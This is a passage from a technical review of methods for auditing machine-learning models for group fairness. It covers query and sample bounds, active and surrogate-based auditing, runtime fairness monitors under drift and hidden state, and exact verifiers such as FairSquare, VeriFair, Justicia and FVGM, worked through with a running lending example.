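For complex models, this advantage disappears in the worst case. For any class with a VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and a radius ε of at most 1/40, there are populations and models for which every method needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. At a radius of 0.015, 1/ε² is about 4,400. A large neural network has a VC dimension far above this, so random sampling is close to optimal in the worst case. An active method can still do better on a particular network, but only if that network is simpler than its class allows.

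Yan and Zhang tested their practical method on logistic regression models trained on COMPAS and on student records, with 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or ordinary active learning, which tries to learn the whole model. One of the two active methods usually had a lower average estimation error than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other.

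All of these guarantees fail if the auditor is wrong about the class. Suppose the lender secretly uses a cut-off of 500 for group A and 600 for group B. If the three test applicants all come from group A, the auditor receives the same answers as before and again concludes that the gap lies between 0.06 and 0.08, when it is actually 0.196.

### Fourier coefficients

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, avoid assuming a model class. They write the model as a sum of simple patterns, one for each set of features, and estimate how much each contributes. Code every yes-or-no feature as +1 or −1, and decisions in the same way. If the features are independent and evenly balanced, the pattern for a set of features is their product, and its Fourier coefficient is

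average of (decision × product of the features in the set)

The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so only a few can be large. To find them, the Active Fourier Auditor starts with all sets of features and splits them by whether they contain the first feature, then the second, and so on. At each step, it uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each branch and drops any branch below a threshold. This method suits robustness and individual fairness, which depend on all the coefficients.

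Demographic parity depends on only one coefficient. If the groups are equally large and the group feature is +1 for A and −1 for B, its coefficient is exactly p_A − p_B, or 0.08 for the lender. The auditor knows in advance which coefficient to estimate and doesn't need to search for large ones. Such a search could even miss it, because the lender's squared coefficient is only 0.0064 and a threshold of 0.01 would discard it. The auditor estimates the coefficient by averaging over random applicants, which is ordinary sampling, so the bound that Ajarra and colleagues prove for group fairness is on the order of ln(4/δ)/ε², the same as Hoeffding's.

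The paper's formula for recovering the gap is also wrong as published. It uses the coefficients of every set that contains the group feature, although the paper's summary correctly states that only the group feature's coefficient matters. If a model's output depends only on one evenly split feature unrelated to group, the gap is zero. With equally large groups, the formula instead gives 1.41, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

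In the experiments, the average error for a logistic regression on COMPAS was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform sampling. For a random forest on a dataset about drug use, the error was 0.120, compared with 0.127 for uniform sampling. These figures are weak evidence because the errors reported for both the neural network and the random forest are the same on COMPAS as on the student data to three decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake.

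### Bias probes

A lender may object that an auditor with enough answers could copy its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) restricts each query to one person from each group and shows the auditor only the differences between the model's decisions about them. With two groups, A and B, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the member of A, −1 if it approves only the member of B, and 0 if it treats them alike. With more groups, the auditor also looks for the pair of groups with the largest average difference.

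The average answer equals the fairness gap no matter how the auditor pairs the applicants, because an average of differences is the difference of the averages. The auditor could therefore estimate the gap by averaging the answers for random pairs. The proposed algorithm instead learns the function, called a bias probe, that predicts the difference for any pair. It draws random pairs, queries only those on which the remaining candidate functions disagree, and removes the candidates that the answer contradicts. If the learned function is wrong for at most a share ε of pairs, the gap calculated from it is within 2ε of the true gap.

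The number of queries depends partly on the class's star number, which is the largest number of pairs for which each pair has a candidate that differs from some reference candidate on that pair alone. Only a query about that pair can rule out the candidate, so the auditor may have to ask about every one of these pairs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most the smaller of the star number and D/ε queries, where D measures the richness of the class much as VC dimension does. Ajarra and Basu conclude that learning is possible only if the star number is finite, but this contradicts their bound, since D/ε can be finite when the star number is not.

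The auditor can also use a learned probe to find where the gap arises. For example, averaging the probe's predictions over pairs with given incomes may show that the model favours group A mainly among low earners. This pattern would not show that income causes the gap.

The restricted answers give the lender only partial protection. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding a small set of queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, but this is a worst-case result, and a particular model may still be easy to identify. An answer of +1 or −1 also reveals both decisions in a pair, and for the lender this happens in half of all random pairs. If auditors could form pairs freely, they could match any member of group A with one known refusal in group B and learn that member's decision. The method prevents this by fixing the random pairing in advance, so the auditor can only accept or skip the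 pairs drawn.

Another version handles a lender that sometimes lies to hide its unfairness. It replaces each query with many queries on similar pairs and takes the most common answer. If each answer has a 30% chance of being misleading, an audit of 1,000 queries with δ = 0.05 needs about 133 repetitions of each query. Repetition doesn't help if half or more of the answers can be misleading.

### Surrogate models for auditing language models

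Nobody can list all the language models that are consistent with a set of answers, so BAFA, the method in *Audit Me If You Can*, uses small language models as surrogates. After each batch of queries, it trains two copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to reproduce the audited model's scores on the queried texts to within a set tolerance. While keeping within that tolerance, it trains one copy to maximize the fairness gap and the other to minimize it. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate. BAFA next queries the texts on which the two copies disagree most, giving extra weight to types of text that are underrepresented so far.

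The gap is again the difference in ranking accuracy between groups. The table gives the number of queries before the average error over 20 runs first fell below 0.02 or 0.05:

| Method | Comments, 0.02 | Comments, 0.05 | Biographies, 0.02 | Biographies, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Surrogates with stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
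| Favouring scores near 0.5 | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

On the comments, which come from the CivilComments dataset, stratified sampling needed 5,956 queries to reach the stricter target, 41 times as many as BAFA. Most of this saving came from the surrogates, which reduced the number to 457 even without active selection. Choosing the queries by disagreement reduced it by a further factor of three. The last row shows that uneven sampling can also be worse than stratified sampling, since concentrating on borderline scores was slower in every column.

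The comments were a favourable test because the audited model was itself a version of BERT, and the researchers had deliberately biased it to create a gap of about 0.14. The biographies were harder because the audited model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger and built differently. BAFA still needed a fifth as many queries at the stricter target. Meeting the looser target of 0.05 shows little here, since the true gaps were between about 0.02 and 0.045 and an auditor could meet it by reporting a gap of zero without making any queries.

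These counts describe average errors, not guarantees. To bound the error of a stratified estimate, *Audit Me If You Can* uses a concentration inequality that, for equal numbers of positive and negative cases, requires

n ≥ (4/ε²) · ln(4/δ)

cases of each kind in each group. (The paper prints 8 instead of 4.) With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 175,000 cases in total, or more than three times the size of the pool.

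BAFA's interval does not provide a guarantee either. It is certain to contain the true gap if one of the surrogates allowed by the tolerance has the same gap as the audited model and training finds the true maximum and minimum. The first condition can fail when no version of BERT behaves like GPT-4.1-mini, just as the single cut-off failed to describe a lender that used two. Both surrogates may then agree with the audited model on every queried text and still have gaps that are too large or too small. The second can fail because training a neural network may stop short of the maximum or minimum, which makes the interval too narrow.

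The measured coverage fits this explanation. The interval contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds on the comments but in only 33.3% on the biographies, although there it missed by less than 0.01 on average. An auditor who cannot query the whole pool cannot tell which situation applies.

An auditor can use a surrogate to estimate approval rates without bias, however poor the surrogate is. The auditor first computes the surrogate's approval rate for everyone in the pool, which takes no queries to the audited model. The auditor then queries the audited model on a fresh random sample, measures the average difference between its decisions and the surrogate's, and adds this difference to the surrogate's rate. If the two models disagree on 5% of cases, the variance per case is at most 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a plain sample at an approval rate of 0.5, so the same precision takes about a fifth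 of the queries. A confidence interval for the average difference has a valid failure probability δ.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

To audit a lending model for equal opportunity, an auditor needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender's records do not contain this. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, study audits in which the auditor can find out by having the lender grant some of the loans the model refused. Their fairness rule is equalised odds, which requires approval rates to be equal across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default.

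They measure an audit by its cost instead of its number of queries. Looking at a refused applicant's record has a small fixed cost, and granting the loan adds a large cost if the borrower defaults. A loan that the borrower repays adds nothing. (The model leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower.)

The simplest method is to grant a loan to every refused applicant until there are enough data on each group. This is wasteful if one group is small. Suppose group B makes up 2% of the lender's applicants and the auditor wants outcomes for 1,000 members of each group. By the time 1,000 members of B have applied, 49,000 members of A have too. The auditor would overrule about 25,080 refusals, nearly all of them in group A. The improved method, RS-Audit, skips applicants from any group it has already sampled enough. In this example it would overrule about 1,080 refusals.

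Das and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, no method can in general cost substantially less than RS-Audit. In their experiments on census and law school data, their algorithms cost about 50% less than the simpler methods.

Assumptions about the population can reduce the cost further. The second setting assumes that, in each group, the records of people who would repay follow one distribution of a known type, such as a normal distribution, and the records of people who would default follow another. The approved applicants are then a truncated sample from these distributions. The auditor can reconstruct the missing part from the shape of the observed part, as one could infer a full bell curve from its right half. The auditor can then use the records of refused applicants, which have no outcomes, to estimate how many of them would repay.

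The number of records still grows with 1/ε², but the number of extra loans does not depend on ε, apart from logarithmic factors. This result requires that the lender approve a known minimum share of both repayers and defaulters in each group, and that the two distributions be far enough apart to distinguish. If the refused applicants do not follow the assumed distributions, the estimate may contain an error that the stated error probability does not cover. The auditor can check the assumption only by granting more loans to people the model refused.

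## When the population or the model changes

Every bound so far applies only to the model the auditor queried and the distribution the cases came from. A bound may not hold for the lender's actual decisions if real applicants come from a different distribution, or if the lender replaces the model after the audit.

### Passing on the wrong population

Suppose the lender's model approves 70% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. Half of group A has a high income, but only 30% of group B does. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.42, and the gap of 0.08 breaks the rule. But the auditor draws artificial applicants from a population model fitted to old data, in which 45% of group B has a high income. Among these applicants, group B's approval rate is 0.48 and the gap is 0.02, so the lender passes.

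VeriFair would return "fair" for the artificial applicants after about 29,500 cases per group. It would need the same number to return "unfair" for real applicants, because the margin is 0.03 in both cases. Drawing more artificial applicants would only narrow the interval around their gap, which differs from the gap among real applicants.

How wrong the gap can be depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of people. The people whom the model approves are one such set, so a group's approval rate can differ between the two distributions by at most this distance. With d_A and d_B for the distances in the two groups,

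|real gap − gap on the population model| ≤ d_A + d_B

and, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ĝ − real gap| ≤ ε + d_A + d_B

If the population model is wrong only about income, d_A is 0 and d_B is 0.15, so the real gap could be as high as 0.17. It is only 0.08 because approval rates in the two income brackets differ by 0.40, so the error adds only 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. A model that approved everyone with a high income and nobody else would reach the limit.

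To certify the lender from an estimate of 0.02, the auditor needs ε + d_A + d_B to be at most 0.03. More queries reduce ε but not the distances d_A and d_B. These are easy to measure when the only feature is income in two brackets, but infeasible to measure over full records, because 30 yes-or-no features already give over a billion types of applicant. An auditor with enough real records to measure the distances should probably run the model on those records instead.

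### Monitoring live decisions

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed model and updates an estimate of the gap after each decision. *Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) presents one as a Python library. Programmers annotate their code with a fairness rule, and the library checks whether the program's decisions in use satisfy it. The people affected by these decisions may differ from those in the training and test data. The method assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. Like VeriFair, it computes an interval for each rate and then combines the intervals.

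In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) relax the independence assumption. As in their 2023 monitors, the events form a Markov chain, so applicants from group A may arrive in runs, or more often after a refusal. But the model approves each of them with the same probability regardless of what happened before, so its decisions on group A are independent of one another even though the arrivals are not.

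The monitor pairs decisions on group A with decisions on group B and averages the differences. If group A applies more often, its unpaired decisions accumulate, and storing them in order could take unlimited memory. The monitor instead stores only the counts of unpaired approvals and refusals, and picks one at random when a decision on group B arrives. This is valid because the decisions are independent and have the same approval rate, so their order doesn't matter. Some fairness measures multiply two probabilities that concern the same event, such as the chance that a member of group A gets a large loan and the chance that they get a small one. One applicant can't get both, so the monitor estimates each probability from a different applicant.

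Henzinger and colleagues offer two kinds of monitor. A pointwise sound monitor gives a fixed-sample interval at each time, while a uniformly sound monitor gives a confidence sequence. A regulator who wants to act as soon as the interval crosses the tolerance needs the uniformly sound monitor.

The uniform guarantee costs a lot with the paper's formula. With δ = 0.05, the intervals for the lender's gap compare as follows:

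| Interval | Radius at 1,000 pairs | Pairs for a radius of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.086 | 8,200 |
| Uniform, union bound over all times | 0.190 | 58,000 |
| Uniform, Henzinger and colleagues | 0.189 | 43,300 |
| Uniform, double-logarithm sequence of Howard and colleagues | 0.130 | 19,900 |

Henzinger and colleagues describe their uniform bound as an exponential improvement on the union bound that Albarghouthi and Vinitsky used. It replaces a logarithm with a double logarithm, which makes no practical difference at 1,000 pairs. Most of the possible improvement comes from better constants, as the last row shows. The comparison also depends on how the union bound divides δ among time steps, which Albarghouthi and Vinitsky do not state. If each time step gets half as much of δ as the one before, the interval for a single rate never becomes narrower than ±0.59, however long the monitor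 runs.

An update took 13 microseconds on average for demographic parity and 22 for equal opportunity. These experiments used only pointwise monitors.

The monitor may also have to wait for outcomes. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues write monitors in RTLola, a language for checking streams of timed data. Their monitors match events about the same person, such as a COMPAS risk score and a later offence, and can limit the time between them. A lender's equal-opportunity monitor could treat a default within two years as a bad outcome, but then the newest loans with complete outcome data would be two years old.

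### When part of the state is hidden

The monitor may record an applicant's group and the decision but not, say, the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extended monitoring to this case. This case is harder because hidden conditions can carry over from one decision to the next, so the recorded events need not form a Markov chain even if the complete events do.

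Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate this with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone alternates between the coins, tossing each for a long time before switching. In the long run half the tosses are heads, but a monitor that assumes a single coin would report a strong bias with high confidence long before the first switch.

To rule out such early verdicts, the hidden-state monitor needs two further assumptions. The chain must start in its stationary distribution, in which the probability of each state stays the same from one step to the next. The auditor must also know an upper bound τ_mix on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the chain takes to forget where it started. (The chain must also be able to reach every state from every other and must not cycle with a fixed period.) For an average over windows of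 w consecutive events, the pointwise radius is then about

3w · √τ_mix × Hoeffding's radius

In the lending experiment of Henzinger and colleagues, the chain had 171 hidden states and the bound on the mixing time was about 170,600 steps. With windows of two events, the confidence interval's radius is about 2,500 times the radius from Hoeffding's inequality. After about 700 million steps, the estimated gap in approval rates had nearly settled, but its 95% interval still ran from −1 to 1. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations, or tens of thousands of years of data from a lender with ten million applicants a year.

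Part of the problem is a loose bound on the mixing time. In a smaller example, a random walk on the corners of a cube, the general bound was 205 steps and a sharper one was 7.5. Using the sharper bound makes the intervals about five times narrower. But the experimenters could calculate these bounds because they had built the chains. An auditor who does not know a bank's transition probabilities would have to assume a bound, and δ does not include the risk that the assumption is wrong.

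Updates for the gap in approval rates took 47 microseconds on average and 0.2 seconds at the slowest. Updates for a simpler measure took 18 microseconds on average and 3.2 seconds at the slowest. The paper's abstract puts every update under a millisecond, but that is true only of the averages.

Hidden features often cause no problems. In the paper's simplest lending chain, the bank returns to the same starting state after each decision, so one applicant's hidden credit score has no effect on the next applicant. Approvals within each group are then independent, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without a mixing time. An auditor needs the wider intervals only if something unseen persists between applicants, such as a lending budget that runs low towards the end of the month.

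### When the rates themselves move

All these monitors assume that the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose the lender treats both groups equally for 9,000 pairs of applicants and then favours group A by 0.20 for the next 1,000. The average gap over all 10,000 pairs is 0.02. If the sample gap is also 0.02, the pointwise interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, which is just inside the tolerance, even though the current gap is four times the tolerance.

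The monitor's interval is still valid for the average gap over the whole period, even if the approval rate changes from one applicant to the next, because Hoeffding's argument requires only that each decision's error average zero given everything that came before. However, that average may be a poor estimate of today's gap.

Cano and colleagues set out what a monitor can do under different assumptions:

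| Assumption | What the monitor can bound |
|---|---|
| None | The share of approvals so far, which it knows exactly |
| Fixed rates | Past, current and future rates |
| Markov chain with visible states | Rates up to any fixed number of steps ahead |
| Markov chain with hidden states, stationary start, known mixing time | Long-run rates |
| Known drift | The current rate and the average of past rates |

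Long-run fairness is impossible to monitor without assumptions. The proof uses a coin that always lands tails up to some step k and always heads afterwards. A monitor that has recorded only tails cannot distinguish this coin from one that will land tails forever. Likewise, a record of equal treatment of any length cannot rule out that a lender will start to discriminate tomorrow.

Known drift means the auditor knows how much each decision changes the rate, but not its starting value. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each outcome, averages the results to estimate the starting rate, and adds the change back to get the current rate. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed change. If the assumed change is too high by 0.0001 per decision, the estimate of the current rate is off by about 0.05 after 1,000 decisions, which is as large as the lender's tolerance.

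### Betting under drift

The betting test tolerates drift better because it compares the two groups at each moment. As long as both have the same approval rate, each bet is fair, even if that common rate rises or falls. Chugg and colleagues therefore leave the test as it is and change only the hypotheses:

- Fair: the gap is zero at every step.
- Unfair: from some step onwards, the gap is always above zero.

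The chance of a false alarm is at most α. A gap that opens and later closes fits neither hypothesis, so the theorem does not guarantee that the test will detect it. The test usually will if the gap lasts long enough.

Suppose the gap opens after n pairs and never falls below Δ again, where Δ is above zero. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of pairs before the alarm is then at most

n + (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ²))

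Chugg and colleagues take this to mean that a long fair period does not slow the test down. But the constant factor also multiplies n, so the bound allows the delay after the change to grow with n. The strategy's guaranteed wealth suggests that the delay does grow. In the test of exact equality with α = 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.08 that exists from the start takes at most about 3,800 pairs if the sample rates match the true ones. If the gap opens after 10,000 fair pairs, the limit is 8,700 further pairs, and after 100,000 it is 23,600. The fair pairs dilute the evidence, and the strategy adjusts its stakes more slowly as data accumulate.

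The auditor can reduce the delay by starting a new game every 1,000 pairs and reserving part of the initial wealth for each. If the k-th game gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), the shares add up to 1 and the total wealth keeps its guarantee. The limits of 8,700 and 23,600 then fall to about 5,700 and 7,400, because a game that starts after the change doesn't include the earlier, fair pairs that would dilute its evidence.

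In the drift experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair random forest. The switch delayed every test. The betting test kept its false-positive rate within α and still outperformed the corrected permutation test. The permutation test's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 0.1, the largest α they tried, because shuffling is valid only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

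### Auditing a model that will be updated

A lender also changes its model deliberately, for example to improve its predictions. A manipulation-proof audit guards against abuse only if the lender leaves its model's answers on every audited case unchanged, which may also rule out useful updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead allows any update that keeps the fairness gap within ε of its current value.

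The lender tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor has a random sample of the current model's decisions and doesn't need to know what kind of model made them. In weak auditing, the auditor looks for one model in the new class with the same gap as the current model. In strong auditing, the auditor identifies all such models, and the lender may then switch to any of them.

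Preserving the gap is a weak requirement. If the current model breaks the rule with a gap of 0.08, so does an update with the same gap. The definition also uses the absolute value of the gap, so an update can preserve the gap but favour the other group. For example, if the lender reversed every decision, the approval rates would change from 0.50 and 0.42 to 0.50 and 0.58.

For a finite class, Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing takes on the order of ln(|F|/δ)/ε² samples, where |F| is the number of models in the class. This is the union bound again, and a million candidates take only about 3.7 times as many samples as one. Their claim that every finite class is strongly auditable goes too far, because the auditor would have to separate models just inside ε from models just outside it. No fixed sample size is enough for that, as with VeriFair at its threshold. A usable version would let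 the auditor either accept or reject borderline models.

For infinite classes, the paper introduces the SP dimension, named after statistical parity. It resembles the VC dimension but is meant to treat patterns of approvals as the same if they produce the same gap. For example, with two applicants from one group and one from the other, linear rules may be able to produce all eight patterns of approvals, but these give only five different gaps. According to the paper, a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and no class with infinite VC dimension is auditable in either sense.

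The claim about strong auditing is plausible because a lender free to use any decision rule can change every decision the auditor has not seen.

The claim appears to be wrong for weak auditing. Suppose again that any rule is allowed and the current gap is 0.08. The auditor can pick the rule that approves the 8% of group A with the highest credit scores and nobody else. This rule also has a gap of 0.08, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate both the current gap and the required cut-off. No lender would want this rule, but it meets the definition. Weak auditing requires only one suitable model, so it need not become harder as the class grows.

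In the experiments, the current model was a logistic regression on COMPAS or student records, and the lender planned to switch to a neural network or a random forest. The auditor could not examine every model in an infinite class, so Ajarra and Basu drew a limited number of candidate models at random and estimated what share of them preserved the gap. With 1,000 samples, their estimate of this share was off by at most 0.005. Their estimate of the gap was off by 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student records, although they write in the text that this error stayed below 0.005.

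A lender that has already chosen its new model can submit it for an ordinary audit. Either way, the result depends on the population. Suppose the lender's current model approves 50% of group A and 48% of group B at every income level, and the lender wants to replace it with the income-based model from the start of this section. On the outdated population model, both lending models have a gap of 0.02, so the update appears to preserve fairness. On real applicants, the update raises the gap from 0.02 to 0.08.

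## The cost of sampling compared with exhaustive checking

Sampling always leaves some chance of error because the auditor sees only part of what the model does. An auditor can remove that chance by accounting for every input. The three main ways to do this are to run the model on every case in a pool, to run it on every possible input, and to calculate the group rates from the model's code or weights without running it.

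### Running every case

If the lender's audit pool holds 2,000 members of each group, 4,000 queries give the pool's exact gap. That is about a fifth of the queries Hoeffding's inequality requires for a radius of 0.015 per group in an unlimited population. Even a large pool may be quick to check in full, since a model that takes a millisecond per decision can process two million records in about 33 minutes. Sampling from a pool is mainly useful when queries are slow or expensive, and in those cases BAFA's surrogates can further reduce the number of queries.

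To cover people outside the pool, the auditor can list every possible record x and weight each decision by how common that record is:

p_A = Σ Pr[x | group A] · f(x)

Three features with 10 values each give 1,000 possible records. Twenty such features give 10²⁰, and an auditor running the model on a billion records per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. The auditor would also need to know the probability of each record.

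The required sample size depends on the radius and the failure probability, not on the number of features or the size of the model. At δ = 0.025, the 9,740 cases per group that suffice for 3 features also suffice for 20. A larger model takes longer to make each decision, and the total time grows in proportion.

### Covering a region with boxes

FairSquare, a tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, analyzes whole regions of inputs instead of listing them individually. It represents each applicant as a point, with one coordinate for every random draw in the population model. The approved members of a group form a region. The group's approval rate is the probability of that region divided by the probability of belonging to the group.

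Finding the probability of an irregular region is hard, but a box, which limits each coordinate to a fixed range, is easy. The draws are independent, so the probability of a box is a product:

Pr[box] = Pr[l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁] · Pr[l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂] · …

FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes:

1. Use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, to find a box that lies entirely inside the region.
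2. Add the probability of this box to the running total, which is a lower bound on the probability of the region.
3. Add a constraint that no later box may overlap this one.
4. Do the same for everything outside the region. One minus that total is an upper bound.
5. Combine the bounds for both groups, and stop if they settle the fairness rule.

Suppose applicants have two independent scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves those whose scores add up to at least 1. The true approval rate is 0.5. The largest box inside the approved region contains everyone with both scores above 0.5, and its probability is 0.25. Removing this box leaves two triangles, each a half-size copy of the approved region. The largest boxes inside them together add 0.125, and the next four add 0.0625. After six rounds, 63 boxes give a lower bound of 0.492, and another 63 on the refused side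 give an upper bound of 0.508.

Both of FairSquare's bounds hold with no failure probability. If it shows that the approval rate is between 0.49 and 0.51 in group A and between 0.41 and 0.43 in group B, the gap is between 0.06 and 0.10, which proves that the lender breaks the rule.

The number of boxes needed grows quickly with the number of features. If the boundary slants across all d features, halving the remaining error takes about 2^(d − 1) times as many boxes, which is twice as many for 2 features, 32 times for 6, and more than 500,000 times for 20. Halving the error of a sample takes four times as many cases regardless of d. For slanted boundaries, the error therefore shrinks faster with boxes than with sampling when there are two features, at the same rate when there are three, and more slowly when there are four or more.

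Decision trees are easier to check exhaustively because they compare one feature at a time with a cut-off, so a limited number of boxes can cover the approved region exactly. This advantage can disappear if one feature depends on another in the population model. The boxes' coordinates are the model's independent random draws, so a cut-off on a feature that combines two draws is a slanted boundary, which boxes can only approximate.

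Choosing the boxes more cleverly is unlikely to eliminate the problem. Albarghouthi and colleagues note that even simpler versions of this volume calculation are #P-hard, which means they are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. No efficient algorithm is known for such problems.

### VeriFair against FairSquare

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on FairSquare's set of 39 problems, which combine 13 small income classifiers (decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks with one or two hidden units) with three population models. In one population model all features are independent, and the other two are Bayesian networks, in which some features depend on others. A classifier counted as fair if its rate of high-income predictions for women was at least 85% of its rate for men. VeriFair ran with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and both tools had 900 seconds per problem.

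VeriFair was faster on 30 of the 39 problems and finished each of them within 200 seconds. FairSquare ran out of time on four. On the other 35, the two tools reached the same verdicts. Some of the results were:

| Classifier | Population model | FairSquare | VeriFair | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 14 conditions | independent | 4.1 s | 120.4 s | 365,503 |
| Decision tree, 44 conditions | independent | 19.5 s | 33.3 s | 68,078 |
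| Decision tree, 44 conditions | second network | over 900 s | 22.1 s | 40,841 |
| Support vector machine, 5 features | second network | 496.7 s | 3.8 s | 12,147 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | independent | 435.6 s | 6.4 s | 20,856 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | second network | over 900 s | 110.9 s | 387,860 |

Eight of the nine problems on which FairSquare was faster had independent features, which fits the explanation about slanted boundaries. FairSquare's advantage was largest on the tree with 14 conditions, where it took 4 seconds and VeriFair took 120. VeriFair spent most of that time running a slow Python program hundreds of thousands of times. When Bastani and colleagues rewrote the classifier and population model in C++, VeriFair took 0.40 seconds. Rewriting them would not help FairSquare, which translates the program into a formula instead of running it.

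The number of samples depended little on the size of the model. With independent features, checking the tree with 44 conditions took less than a fifth as many samples as checking the tree with 14. Neither tree uses sex as an input, so both treat men and women equally in this population and have the same margin. The smaller tree probably took more samples to check because it predicts a high income less often, and low rates make a ratio harder to estimate.

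Timings for single problems are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the original evaluation by Albarghouthi and colleagues, FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems. For a support vector machine with six features, it had only narrowed the ratio to between 0.02 and 35.3 after 900 seconds. In the later comparison by Bastani and colleagues, it solved the same problem in 5.4 seconds, probably because they used a newer version, but it timed out on two decision trees that it had solved before.

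A much larger test used the neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. Together with the network that generates artificial sketches, it has about 16 million parameters, whereas the largest neural network problem in FairSquare's set has 37. FairSquare cannot analyse the sketch classifier because it does not support programs with open-ended loops. VeriFair reached a verdict at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ after 28,000 samples and 606 seconds (the paper's introduction gives 697 seconds). At δ = 10⁻⁵ it took 14,000 samples and 301 seconds, so making an error 100,000 times less likely only doubled the number of samples and the running time.

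The margin between the true ratio and the threshold affects running time far more than the size of the network does. The run with a threshold near this classifier's true ratio was still unfinished after 96 hours. Bastani and colleagues point out that numerical integration, which FairSquare uses, would also slow down near the threshold because it too would need increasingly precise estimates.

### Fairness as a satisfiability problem

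Exact methods can be faster than sampling when the model has a simple form. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, turn the model into a logical formula and calculate the probability that the formula is true. In their example, a decision tree decides who can get health insurance. People with a fitness score of at least 0.61 need an income score of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs at least 0.69. With F, I and J for these three conditions, the tree approves a person if

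(not F or I) and (F or J)

An ordinary satisfiability problem asks whether any combination of values makes a formula true. In stochastic satisfiability, some variables are random, and the solver calculates the probability that the formula is true. It removes one variable at a time. If F is true with probability p, then

Pr[formula] = p · Pr[formula when F is true] + (1 − p) · Pr[formula when F is false]

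Among people aged 40 or over, F, I and J have probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.18, so the approval rate is 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.18, or about 0.19. Among younger people the probabilities are 0.82, 0.88 and 0.01, and the approval rate is 0.72. The tree does not use age as an input, but the ratio of the older group's approval rate to the younger group's is only 0.26.

Justicia can also search for the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates without listing every group. It treats the protected attributes as variables that the solver sets, first to maximize the probability of approval and then to minimize it. This is useful because 20 yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups.

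However, this search gives each feature the same probability in every group, so it misses indirect discrimination. In a second example from the paper, fit men get insurance whatever their income, and the other rules stay the same. The search finds approval rates of 0.46 for the most favoured group and 0.43 for the least favoured, a gap of 0.03. If we instead use the separate probabilities for each age group and assume that sex does not affect fitness or income, the rates range from 0.19 to 0.82. With the lender's tolerance of 0.05, the search would therefore pass a model whose gap is 0.63. Justicia can use separate probabilities for each group, but Ghosh and colleagues found that its running time then grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes.

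In tests on eight models, a decision tree and a logistic regression for each of four datasets, Justicia took at most one second per model. VeriFair took between 0.8 and 296 seconds and was faster than Justicia on only one model, while FairSquare exceeded 900 seconds on five.

Their accuracy test is less convincing. FairSquare and VeriFair both gave a ratio of 0.99 for the insurance tree, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Justicia is more accurate. But if fitness and income do not depend on age, the tree approves 43% of both age groups, so the true ratio is 1. The two older tools probably received a population model without that dependence, in which case their answer was nearly right.

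Ghosh, Basu and Meel, in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, present a faster method, FVGM, for linear models. Such a model approves an applicant if a weighted sum of yes-or-no features reaches a cut-off. Let Q(i, t) be the probability that the features from number i onwards contribute at least t. Then

Q(i, t) = pᵢ · Q(i + 1, t − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · Q(i + 1, t)

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and pᵢ is the probability that an applicant has it. Many combinations of features leave the same amount still to reach, so FVGM calculates each value of Q once and reuses it. With 20 features and positive whole-number weights that add up to 200, about 4,000 values replace more than a million combinations.

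This shortcut relies on independent features. FVGM can handle correlated features, but each feature in its Bayesian network can double the running time. The correlations are still worth including. In tests on support vector machines with five features, the true ratio averaged 0.089, FVGM's answer averaged 0.094, and the three older tools gave at least 0.233.

Of 100 problems with linear models, FVGM finished all 100 within 900 seconds, VeriFair more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most 5. VeriFair did well even on the kind of model FVGM was designed for, and it would have worked on a different kind without changes.

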